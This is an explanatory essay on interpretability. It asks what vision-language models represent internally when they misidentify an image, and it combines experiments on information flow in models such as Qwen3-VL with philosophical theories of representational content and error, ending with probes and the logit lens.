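# What Vision-Language Models Represent Internally When They Misidentify an Image

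## A misidentified image and the path it takes through the model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. A VLM misidentifies an image when its answer is wrong about what kind of thing is pictured, which individual it is, or what properties it has. For example, it might call a cow a horse, mistake one actor for another, or describe a white cap as black.

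The wrong word alone does not show what the network represented internally before producing it. The network may have represented the cow and lost that information later, or it may never have distinguished cows from horses in that light. These faults would need different repairs. Researchers can investigate because several developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can record and alter the internal activity.

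In an invented example, a photograph shows a cow side on in a field at dusk, dark against a paler sky. A VLM is asked "What animal is this?" and answers "horse". The *content* of an internal state is what the state represents, and it determines what would make the state correct or mistaken. There are at least eight candidates for the content of the states behind this answer.

| What the state might represent | What would make it correct | How it fares on the cow photograph |
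|---|---|---|
| This particular animal | It picks out the animal in the picture | Correct; any error lies in what the model adds about the animal |
| The kind cow | The animal is a cow | Correct, and at odds with the answer |
| The kind horse | The animal is a horse | Mistaken |
| A broader kind, large hoofed animal | The animal is of that broader kind | Correct, but too coarse to choose a name |
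| An appearance that cows and horses share, such as a dark, long-legged outline | The animal looks that way here | Correct |
| "Horse or cow at dusk" | The animal is a horse, or a cow in bad light | Correct |
| The word "horse" | "Horse" is the next word | Correct as a forecast of the output, wrong as a reply to the question |
| The expected answer for such a scene | "Horse" is the usual answer for scenes like this | Possibly correct about such scenes, whatever this animal is |

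The state is plainly mistaken about the animal only if it represents the kind horse. On most of the other readings, the state is accurate and the error arises when the model turns it into a word. The reading "horse or cow at dusk" is awkward because it raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, a state that both horses and some cows cause can never be wrong. The state might also represent the word "horse", since a VLM learns to continue text and some of its states may concern only the next word and nothing outside the text. Finally, a state may track one individual without classifying it, as a person can follow a shape across a field without knowing what it is.

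### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation and its *content*. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing. In a neural network, it might be the activation of one unit or a direction in activation space. The content is the outside object, property or category that the vehicle stands for. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both, and the confusion matters in the cow case. Suppose somebody finds an activation pattern that becomes strong for photographs of horses and also for the dusk photograph. They have found a vehicle, but its content could still be the category "horse", the broader category, the shared outline or the word "horse".

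The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates the same worry with a simpler example, an image classifier that seems to represent dogs but may only represent fluffy-looking things. Under the definition that Williams and colleagues use, a representation must also have the function of encoding information and so driving appropriate behaviour. A pattern that only correlates with cows, and that no later computation uses, would not qualify.

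### From photograph to image tokens

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small projection network, and a language decoder, which writes the answer. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes these parts for one widely studied family, whose developers call the projection network the merger.

The encoder first cuts the photograph into square patches. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, according to the configuration table in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. A layer is one round of computation that updates each vector using its current value and information from the others. After the last layer, the vector for the patch at the cow's head also depends on the field and the sky.

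The merger then compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one vector of the size the decoder takes. Each of these vectors fills one position in the decoder's input, called an *image token*. With 16-pixel patches, each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a 640 × 480 photograph becomes 300 image tokens. If only a horn a few pixels long distinguishes this cow from a horse, that cue has to remain as a slight difference in the vectors of one or two image tokens.

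Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* that word tokens have well-defined meanings but image tokens have no explicit ones. These image vectors get their role only from training. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data, and then trained the encoder, merger and decoder together.

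The information available from the encoder also changes with depth. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports an experiment that removed progressively more of the encoder's later layers and translated the resulting decoder input into words. Attributes emerged in the shallow-to-middle layers, and an object's specific category emerged only in the deeper ones. So for the dusk photograph, a middle layer might already represent "dark and long-legged" but not yet whether the animal is a cow or a horse. Qwen3-VL passes both kinds of information to the decoder. Besides using the encoder's final output, it adds features from three earlier encoder levels to the decoder's first three layers, a design known as DeepStack.

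Some models don't have the three-part structure. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in raw image patches. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that a single matrix multiplication, with position information and some normalisation, replaces the encoder. Each image token covers 48 by 48 pixels, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026). In a model like this, the decoder does almost all the work of telling cows from horses.

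### One photograph, thousands of hidden states

The decoder receives the image tokens, then the tokens of the question, and sends them all through its own stack of layers. A *hidden state* is the vector of activations at one position and one layer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

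$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is what *attention* brings in from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small network that works on position $i$ alone. Only attention moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens' hidden states are the same whether the question is "What animal is this?" or "Is the gate open?"

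The last position before the answer begins is where everything has to arrive. The model takes the *final prompt-token state* at the top layer, $h_N^L$, multiplies it by a matrix $E$ with one row for each entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_N = \mathrm{softmax}(E h_N^L)$$

For the dusk photograph, this might give "horse" a probability of 0.55 and "cow" 0.30 (invented figures). These are probabilities of words rather than of what the animal is, since part of the 0.55 may come from how often "horse" follows questions like this.

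"The internal state" of a VLM is therefore an imprecise phrase. According to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has 36 decoder layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. With 300 image tokens and, say, 20 text tokens, one pass through the decoder produces 11,520 hidden states, or about 29 million numbers, and the encoder has its own states. One state may encode the outline, another the category "cow", and the state at the final prompt token the word "horse".

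In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured single objects in 64 photographs from red to blue, then gave the red version to one of the decoder's entry points and the blue version to the other. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, recolouring the object only at the main input changed 65–74% of the answers about it, while recolouring it only in the features that enter at later layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, by contrast, whose later entries carry a sharper view of the picture, recolouring at the later entries changed 63% of answers and recolouring at the main one changed 5%. Normally both entries carry the same picture, so neither a correct answer nor, presumably, an ordinary wrong one can show which entry determined it.

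The later features influence the model's answers more when the main image is blurred. In Du and colleagues' tests on synthetic striped shapes, later features with the wrong stripe direction switched 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the main image was clean and 81% when it was mildly blurred. Dusk might have a similar effect on a photo of a cow, although darkness would degrade both the main image and the later features, and these experiments tested colours and stripes, not kinds of animal.

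### How the image reaches the answer

Question tokens enter the decoder as plain words and pick up information about the image as they pass through it. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave an early demonstration in *What's in the Image?*. They gave 80 photographs to the 76-billion-parameter model InternVL2 with the instruction "describe the image" and blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens. Another language model then compared the objects in the new description with those in the original, using the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. When the answer tokens could get information about the image only through the question tokens, the score was 0.4, and the model still named the prominent objects. When the question tokens could not draw on the image, the score fell to 0, and the model repeatedly apologised or replied that it had no access to visual content.

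Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the question tokens store a compressed description of the whole image. The 0.4 result supports this well. The 0 result seems weaker evidence, because a model that outputs an apology may have lost the signal that there is an image to describe, while the image's contents remain in the image tokens.

The details lost in the 0.4 condition are directly relevant to misidentification. A marine's white cap became black, and his uniform became an "outfit". In a related test, Kaduri and colleagues kept only the question tokens from a first pass and asked the model new yes/no questions. It scored 70% on the identity of celebrities, compared with 83% when it had the full image. On colours it scored 47%, compared with 87%, where chance is about 50%. The question tokens capture the gist of an image better than its details. The middle layers of the decoder transferred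 most of this information. When the model could attend to the image tokens only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, about as high as the noisy comparison allowed.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar route in the smaller LLaVA models with specific questions. Information from the whole image reached the question tokens in the lowest layers, information about the relevant objects followed around the tenth layer, and the question tokens passed the result to the last position in the middle layers. They also applied a vocabulary readout, which translates a hidden state into the words it makes most likely, to the last position. The right answer appeared there in lower case about halfway through the layers and was capitalized only in higher ones. The models apparently select the word before its capitalization. We cannot tell from the readout whether the lower-case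 stage represents an animal or still only a word.

Newer work suggests that plain object recognition takes a more direct route. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) took pairs of images that call for different answers to the same question, and copied hidden states from one run into the other. When they replaced the states of the question's tokens at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, the named object still matched the image tokens in 97% of 61 pairs of natural photographs. For spatial relations, such as whether one thing is left of another, the answer matched the replaced question tokens in 91% of cases. This suggests that when the model is asked "What animal is this?", the final position takes the kind of animal directly from the image tokens. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt made recognition depend more on the question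 tokens, so with "Is this a cow or a horse?" information from the same photograph might pass through those tokens instead.

The question tokens hold a usable copy of the visual information in any case. Salazar and colleagues gave the model random noise as its image, inserted the question-token states from a run with the real photograph, and got the right object 82% of the time. This helps explain why experiments that block attention have led to conflicting accounts, because a model can fall back on a route it does not normally use. Earlier questions in the same conversation may also supply visual information. In all 14 models that *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) examines, later questions draw on visual information held in the tokens of earlier ones.

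Kim and colleagues asked ten models for the main object in a picture. Image information went mainly to the last few positions, which mark the start of the model's turn, and it came from both the object and some background tokens. A strip of fence behind the cow could therefore contribute to "horse". Zhang, Salazar, Kim and their colleagues analysed questions that the models answered correctly, while Kaduri and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own first description, right or wrong. It is reasonable to guess that a misidentified photograph takes the same path, but these experiments did not test this.

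### Where an identification can fail

An identification can break down at four places along the path.

The states may not distinguish the candidates. If the encoder and merger give the cow at dusk nearly the same vectors as a horse in the same light, those vectors can carry at most the shared outline or the broader category, and no later layer can recover the lost difference. Sometimes the photograph itself lacks the cue needed to tell the animals apart, and the error can hardly be attributed to the model.

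The model may also represent the right answer internally but still give the wrong one. For example, the image tokens may encode the category "cow", while the state at the final prompt token favours "horse" because one expects horses in a fenced paddock at evening.

A model can recognize something without connecting it to a name or to facts about it. This is clearer with individuals than with kinds. If the cow were a famous prize-winner, the model's states might distinguish her from every other cow, yet the decoder might still fail to get from those states to her name or the farm she comes from.

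The answer can also come from words in the question or the image. The question might have been "What breed is this horse?", or a sign on the fence in the photograph might read HORSES. The word then reaches the final position as text, and the states derived from the animal's shape may not have contributed to the answer.

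## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

This section uses "horse state" for a hidden state that appears for nearly every photograph of a horse and also for the cow at dusk. The name identifies the state without settling what it represents. Anyone who says the state is mistaken about the cow has to explain why it represents horses rather than "horses or cows at dusk", which would make it correct in both cases. This is called the disjunction problem. Philosophers have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly using frogs and bacteria as examples, and much of the argument carries over to neural networks.

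### Why correlation cannot produce a mistake

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a strict version: a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F always causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained in 1987 why this theory leaves no room for error. Cats usually cause a certain kind of belief in Joan, but today a small fox causes it. Cats are therefore not its only cause, so by the theory it cannot mean "cat". It must mean "cat or small fox", because that is what always causes it. A small fox is present, so Joan's belief is true. The same reasoning makes every other apparent error correct, because anything that causes the state becomes part of what it represents.

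In Fred Dretske's work on information, a state indicates a condition when the condition holds and its probability, given the state and certain background conditions, is one. A state therefore cannot indicate something false. When the animal is a cow, the horse state does not indicate a horse, but it does not misindicate one either. A probability of one is also a very strict requirement for a trained network, since a single odd photograph that produces the horse state without a horse can violate it.

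A looser measure such as mutual information doesn't help. The information that a state $S$ shares with some fact $X$ about the photograph is

$$I(S;X) = H(S) - H(S \mid X)$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the state is on, and $H(S \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. Take an invented set of 1,000 photographs, with 480 horses, 500 cows in daylight and 20 cows at dusk. The horse state is on for the horses and the dusk cows, which is half the set, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit. Knowing whether a photograph shows a horse leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty, so the state shares 0.88 bits with "horse". Knowing whether it shows a horse or a cow at dusk leaves none, so the state shares the full 1 bit with the disjunction. Anyone who takes the content to be whatever shares most information with the state has to choose the disjunction.

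This is true whatever the numbers are. If the image alone determines whether a state is on, no category can share more information with the state than "images that turn this state on", and no image in that category can count as an error.

Choosing the simplest category, even if it misses a few cases, doesn't settle what the state is about. It would rule out "horse or cow at dusk" in favor of "horse", but "dark, long-legged outline" is also simple, and the cow fits it. The preference for simplicity is also the researcher's, so it doesn't explain what makes the state itself wrong.

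Another repair is to count only the causes that operate in favourable conditions. If only horses cause the state in daylight, it means "horse", and the dusk cow is an error. But it is hard to say which conditions are favourable without assuming the answer, and conditions that are good for human eyes may not be good for a network. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss adversarial perturbations, which are alterations to an image that people may not notice but that change a network's classification. They imagine a network trained to blink at photographs of stop signs. It responds to S, a very complicated structural property of the image data that most of the stop signs in training happened to have. If the network fails to blink at a perturbed stop sign, it has misclassified the image only if it is a stop-sign detector. If it is an S detector, it made no error, because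 the perturbed image lacks S.

### Function as a standard of error

*Teleosemantic* theories explain misrepresentation as a failure to perform a function. A heart that stops has failed because its function is still to pump blood. Similarly, the horse state is mistaken about the cow if its function is to occur when a horse is present, however often it occurs at other times. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that caused them to be selected. This usually means natural selection, but several of these philosophers think learning can also create functions.

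Philosophers who explain a state's content by its history disagree about which part of that history determines the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system uses it. Ruth Millikan focuses on the system that uses the signal. On her account, the signal's content is the condition that had to hold for that system to do its job in the normal way on the past occasions that explain why prey-catching systems survived. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when food was there, so the signal means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake.

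Karen Neander bases a signal's meaning on what the system producing it had the function of responding to. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured detecting it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory that is what the signal means. Responding to the speck of dirt is therefore not an error. The theory still allows for errors, such as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

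Nicholas Shea's theory (2018) is perhaps the easiest to apply to a network. It requires that the system produce some outcome across a range of inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to survival must have stabilised that outcome, although Shea also accepts functions from design. The internal parts that produce the outcome must also have a usable relation to the world, such as a correlation. For a VLM, the outcome could be naming animals correctly across many photographs. Training stabilised it, and the horse state contributed through its correlation with horses.

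Millikan's and Neander's theories can imply opposite conclusions about the dusk photograph. On Millikan's theory, the state means "horse" and is mistaken if the later layers performed their function in training only when a horse was in the picture. On Neander's theory, the state is correct if the earlier layers acquired the function of responding to a horse-like outline, and the mistake occurs when later layers turn the outline into a name.

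The frog example is difficult to apply to networks. If training included no cows at dusk, it never penalised the state for responding to them. A defender can reply that training never rewarded that response either, and that the state persists because of the horses. This seems fair, but it assumes that the state was useful for detecting horses rather than horse-like outlines.

The more serious difficulty is that training scores a model's output, not its individual states. A network could name every animal correctly with a component that responds to horses, submarines and cows at dusk, as long as other components distinguished them. Training would not correct such a component. The whole model might then have the function of naming animals while many of its parts had no function that an ordinary word describes.

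### What each stage of training rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the vectors inside a network could be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret its output. Their question comes from Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", which he illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

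"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call "grounding" and argues that the basic one is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents. A model that links the word "horse" to image vectors has sensorimotor grounding, which connects some vectors to other vectors but leaves open what any of them are about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and it must have the right history. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, their later post on the Brains Blog, explains that a state has the right history if selection, through evolution, learning or training, kept it because carrying that information helped the system. VLMs easily meet the first condition, since a photograph of a horse carries information about the horse that stood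 in front of the camera. Whether they meet the second depends on what lowers the training loss, the number that training is designed to reduce.

#### Matching images with captions

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, learns from batches of image–caption pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vector for image $i$ and the vector for caption $j$, the part of the loss that concerns the images is

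$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches. The loss falls when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions. Distinguishing horses from cows lowers the loss only if it helps tell apart captions in the batch. In a batch with one farm animal, a rough four-legged outline may be enough to match the image to its caption. If someone has captioned a photo of a cow at dusk "horse", matching the photo to that incorrect caption lowers the loss.

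Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP is not referentially grounded, because they see no obvious mechanism by which its training could give it a function that concerns the world. Success in training means pairing images with the right captions, whatever the photographs show. Their conclusion seems too strong, because they also suggest, more tentatively, that a network trained only to predict moves in a board game may come to represent the board, since that is the efficient way to predict the moves. People mostly write "horse" under a photograph because it shows a horse, so tracking horses should be an efficient way to match captions. Their suggestion is about domains with strict rules, unlike photographs of farms, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

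#### Predicting the next token

When a decoder learns to continue text about an image, the loss for each token is $-\log P(w_t \mid \text{image}, w_{<t})$, where $w_t$ is the next token in the text and $w_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the *proximate* function of such a model. Success at this function depends only on the text, so a state that favours "horse" succeeds if "horse" comes next. They contrast this with an *ultimate* function, a broader task that the model performs by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately.

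Next-token training can reward different internal states for predicting the same word. Predicting "horse" after "This animal is a" requires the picture, while the text is nearly enough after "The jockey climbed onto the". A state that supplies the usual word can therefore develop alongside one that tracks the animal. If most paddock scenes in training contained horses, the state that supplies the usual word did what training shaped it to do when it favoured "horse" for the cow.

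#### Tuning on human judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and developers then train the first model to score well with it. Because truthfulness depends on how the world is, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that this training gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, so that a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard. They thought the same would apply to multimodal models tuned this way. They also suggested that models such as GPT-4 might already qualify on some tasks through *in-context learning*, where the prompt sets a task whose success depends on the world and the weights stay fixed.

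Human feedback is the best reason so far to call the horse state mistaken, but it is an incomplete one. The raters see the same photograph as the model, so if they can't tell that the animal is a cow, they will reward "horse". The model in any case learns from the reward model's prediction of their ranking. The answer a rater would accept matches what the animal is on easy photographs but differs on difficult ones, which are the ones that matter here.

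Further training may also change what counts as an error. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that trains a network to detect loans that will default, then retrains it to minimise the money lost. The retrained network makes more wrong predictions of both default and non-default. They point out that these are errors only if the network is still a default detector. It may now be a detector of costly defaults, in which case its performance has not worsened. Suppose that tuning penalised a VLM heavily for missing horses and lightly for false alarms. One could say that its horse state now means "possibly a horse". But Coelho Mollo and Millière mention prey animals that often register a predator when none is there, because a false alarm does little harm and a miss may be fatal. They count these false alarms as misrepresentations. A high rate of false alarms is therefore compatible with a state that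 means "possibly a horse" and with one that means "horse" and is often wrong.

In the later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond "patterns in pixel space". They find recent models that control robots more promising, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the robot sees with what it does and whether it succeeds. If a robot had to put a bridle on the animal, its success would not depend on anyone's caption.

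### Contents that selection cannot separate

Even a complete record of training may be compatible with several accounts of what an internal state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Dretske's example of an ocean bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it point towards magnetic north, which leads it down into sediment with little oxygen. Somebody holding a bar magnet nearby can lead it up to its death. The magnets then misrepresent its surroundings if their function is to indicate safe water, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The history of selection may not settle which function they have, because the bacterium detects safe water only by detecting the magnetic field, and selection favoured both together.

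The path from a horse to the word "horse" has several stages. A horse has a certain shape, the shape produces a pattern of light, the camera turns the light into pixels, and somebody looking at the picture writes a caption. In most training examples all of these occur together, so training that favours a response to one also favours a response to the rest. Several proposals exist for deciding which of them the model's internal state is about.

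Neander argues that a state is about the farther of two causes if responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to the farther one, and not the other way round. A visual system responds to light from an object in order to respond to the object, so the object is the content. On this account, the model's horse state would be about a horse-shaped thing rather than pixels. It probably would not be about horses as a kind, because the model is sensitive to a horse's visible features and not to whatever else makes the animal a horse.

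Dretske proposed that a creature's internal state can be determinately about a distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. There is then no fixed list of nearer signs that the state could mean instead. A VLM might recognise a horse from a photograph, a cartoon or a hoofprint, which gives it more ways to detect its target than the bacterium has. But once training ends and the weights are fixed, the model can't gain new ways except through its prompt. Philosophers also dispute whether an open-ended list would solve the problem.

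A story by Paul Pietroski shows how much the remaining candidates can differ. Imaginary creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection preserves the mutation only because it helps them avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that the place is free of snorf, which she accepts, while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted among the snorf.

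A model trained on captions resembles the kimu, since it responds to how an animal looks and benefits from matching what people wrote. The dusk cow corresponds to the red flag in Pietroski's test, because in both cases responding to the look doesn't bring the benefit. The test shows what the kimu respond to, but it did not change Millikan's view of what their state represents.

Image backgrounds make it even harder to determine what a VLM's internal state is about. Frogs also needed oxygen to benefit from catching flies, but their signal does not mean "oxygen present". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common explanation, which is that a signal's content includes only conditions that do not normally hold in the signal's absence. This rule excludes oxygen, but it is less effective at excluding fences and saddles, which are more common in photographs of horses than in other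 photographs and may have helped the model to name the horses.

One could also accept that the indeterminacy is real. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, yet "bald" has a meaning and is plainly false of many people. Similarly, it might be false that the horse state means "cow" or "submarine", but there might be no fact about whether it means "horse" or "horse-shaped animal". Then there would also be no fact about whether the state is mistaken about the cow at dusk, even though the model's answer is plainly wrong.

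This seems to me the most likely outcome for many states. Experiments would still be useful, because they could eliminate candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related possibility, that a network's contents may be partly or wholly alien and match no human concept. "Horse" and "horse-shaped" would then both approximate something we have no word for.

### The right animal and the wrong kind

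If a model is shown a cow and answers "horse", the answer is wrong about that cow only if something connects the answer to it. Misidentification therefore involves both *reference* to an individual and *attribution* of a kind to it, and the attribution can be wrong even when the reference succeeds.

Cappelen and Dever give separate accounts of reference and predication for AI systems, using an invented credit-scoring network, SmartCredit, that rates an applicant named Lucie as high risk. For reference, they adapt the idea of a mental file, a cluster of properties that a system treats as belonging to one object. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, they suggest that a file is about the dominant causal source of its information, rather than whichever object best fits the properties in it. A file can therefore be about Lucie even if everything in it is false of her.

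They apply this to information supplied in training, but it extends naturally to a single photograph. The image tokens that cover the animal get most of their information from the cow. If the model builds a cluster such as "dark, long-legged, horse" from those tokens, the cluster is about the cow, and "horse" is a false entry in it. The account is weakest on what makes a source of information "dominant". Kim and colleagues found that the background contributes information too, and Cappelen and Dever concede that which source counts as dominant may depend on what the interpreters care about.

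Mistakes about individuals are more complicated because they involve a second object. In an example from Evans, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later a different man settles there. The older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, because most of what they associate with the name comes from him. As they learn more about the newcomer, the name can come to refer to him instead. A VLM that gives one actor another's name is like the villagers when the newcomer first arrives. Its stored facts come from the actor it names, and its visual information comes from the actor in the picture. Both may be accurate about the actor they come from, and the error is in combining them.

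We also need to explain what joins a property to an object. A vector for "horse" and a vector derived from the cow can be active at the same time without the model attributing any property to the cow. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an internal act counts as attributing a property, which they call *predication*, because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. Their example is wasps trained to find explosives. A wasp sorts an object with the things that smell of TNT by flying to it. On this account, a VLM attributes being a horse to the cow only if the "horse" vector has the function of affecting what the model says about that particular animal.

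The function could come from the designers' intentions, from whatever corresponds to survival for the system, or from the joint aims of the system and its users. Cappelen and Dever leave the choice open and say they are showing how such theories could apply to AI without endorsing any.

Philosophers also disagree about whether attributing a property to a thing is enough for a mistake. Peter Hanks holds that an act that attributes greenness to a thing is already true or false. Scott Soames holds that we can attribute a property without committing ourselves, as when we imagine a red ball. Suppose a VLM's middle layers attribute "horse" to the animal and its later layers attribute "cow". The model then contained a false representation that was later replaced, on Hanks's view, but on Soames's it may only have represented a possibility without commitment. The same two readings are available for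 the dusk photograph if several candidate kinds are active before only one remains.

On Cappelen and Dever's approach, we should interpret a system in whatever way gives its interpreters the most knowledge. This makes it easy to say that the output "horse" means horse, but it also makes content depend partly on the users. Coelho Mollo and Millière are looking for content that a state has whether or not anybody interprets it. We need that kind of content to determine whether the state is wrong *by the model's own standard*.

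### Judging a state by its predictions

On a rival approach, what a state is about depends on what it leads the system to expect, not on where it came from. Suppose somebody shines a torch on the animal. An observer who took it for a horse expects a mane and no horns, while one whose concept was "horse or cow at dusk" expects either animal's features with some probability. If the torch reveals a cow, the first observer was objectively wrong and the second was not. So the original state was a mistaken "horse" state if it produced bad predictions, and an accurate "horse or cow at dusk" state if its predictions were suitably divided between the two animals.

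This approach has clear advantages over one based on functions. It applies even to things that played no role in any selection process. For example, someone can mistake a comet for a star although nothing in our evolution depended on the difference. It also works when the training data is secret. And it makes the disjunction problem testable, because a researcher can ask a VLM about horns, hooves or milk, or show it a brighter version of the picture.

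But we would still have to explain what gives a prediction its content, such as what makes a prediction of "no horns" about horns. For a system that predicts its own future input, one could do this by comparing the prediction with the input that arrives. Most VLMs learn to predict the next token, though, and by that standard "horse" is a good prediction for any photograph that people would caption "horse".

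A bad prediction also doesn't show where the error occurred. An accurate state that means "long-legged outline" could lead to the prediction "no horns" because later layers make an unwarranted inference from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau's theory faces the same difficulty with beliefs. He takes a belief's truth condition to be, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. If I want food and go to the fridge, the belief behind this is true if there is food in the fridge. But to get the food, I also need true beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can walk. Papineau answers by comparing different sets of beliefs that share one member and working out what that member contributes. This method carries over quite well to networks, where a researcher can keep one state fixed and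 vary everything around it.

I think the predictions an internal state leads a model to make are better as evidence of what the state is about than as a definition of it. A state that leads a model to predict manes and riders probably represents something closer to "horse" than to "dark outline", whatever determines what it represents.

### What each theory would have an experimenter measure

A researcher who accepts Millikan's, Shea's or Coelho Mollo and Millière's account needs to know the training history, including which examples shaped the state and which of the properties that occurred together in those examples made it useful. A model's published weights do not reveal this, but researchers can instead train small models on controlled data. One training set could pair images of cows at dusk with the caption "cow", a second could pair them with "horse", and a third could leave them out.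 If the horse state still responds to cows at dusk after training on the first set, training penalised that response, which is a good reason to call the state mistaken. After training on the second set, the same response is one that training rewarded. After training on the third, the theories still give different answers, because the training data included no such cows.

*Present causes* matter most for Dretske's notion of indication and for reference through a dominant source. They also matter for Neander, although she needs the history as well to say which responses are functions. To study present causes, an experimenter changes the photograph and observes how the state changes. Brightening the cow in small steps, giving a horse the outline of a cow, or removing the fence would show which feature the state responds to. Replacing the animal while keeping the field would show whether the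 state's information comes mainly from the animal. For the reason Fodor gave, none of these results alone would settle whether a response to the cow is an error.

Researchers can measure *downstream use* by changing the state and observing how the model's answers change. This method suits Millikan's emphasis on the consumer, Cappelen and Dever's account of attribution, and the prediction-based view. Coelho Mollo and Millière also want a theory of content for networks to help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. Suppose researchers copy the horse state into runs with other pictures and ask a range of questions. If the model's answers now describe an animal that has a mane, has no horns and could carry a rider, the state works like the category "horse". If only the answer to "What animal is this?" changes, the state works more like the word "horse".

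## Reading the object and the answer out of hidden states

A hidden state in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is a list of 2,560 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they relate to cows. To interpret hidden states, researchers mostly use the vocabulary readout and the *probe*, a small classifier they train to predict a label from hidden states.

### Probes and vocabulary readouts

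The simplest probe is linear. For a hidden state $h$ and $K$ possible labels, it computes

$$P(y=k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)}$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights for label $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. One hidden state goes in, and a probability for each label comes out. To train the probe, a researcher runs the VLM on labelled photographs, saves the state at a chosen position and layer, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The VLM itself stays fixed. A cow-or-horse probe on a state of 2,560 numbers has 5,122 adjustable values, which is a lot for a few hundred photographs.

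Researchers also have to choose which hidden state to probe. *Line of Sight* (2025) averages the states of all image tokens at one layer of the model LLaVA-Next, while other experiments use the state of the final prompt token. The image tokens' states usually cannot depend on the question, so a probe on them can at most find what the model is inclined to call the animal. The final prompt token's state may also hold the word the model is about to produce.

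The best-known vocabulary readout is the *logit lens*. It applies the vocabulary matrix $E$, which the model itself uses only at the top layer, to any position $i$ and any layer $\ell$:

$$P_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E h_i^{\ell})$$

The logit lens needs no labels or training, and it gives a probability for each of the 151,936 entries in this Qwen3-VL's vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to limit the choice to cow or horse in advance. But $E$ was trained to predict the next word, so the lens can favour a word that would come next over the word for what the image shows. *LatentLens* (2026) gives an example from an image of written text. The paper's own method, which compares image tokens with the states of words in context, found "couch" at one image token, where the logit lens gave "potato". A token over a cow might similarly favour "boy" or "bell".

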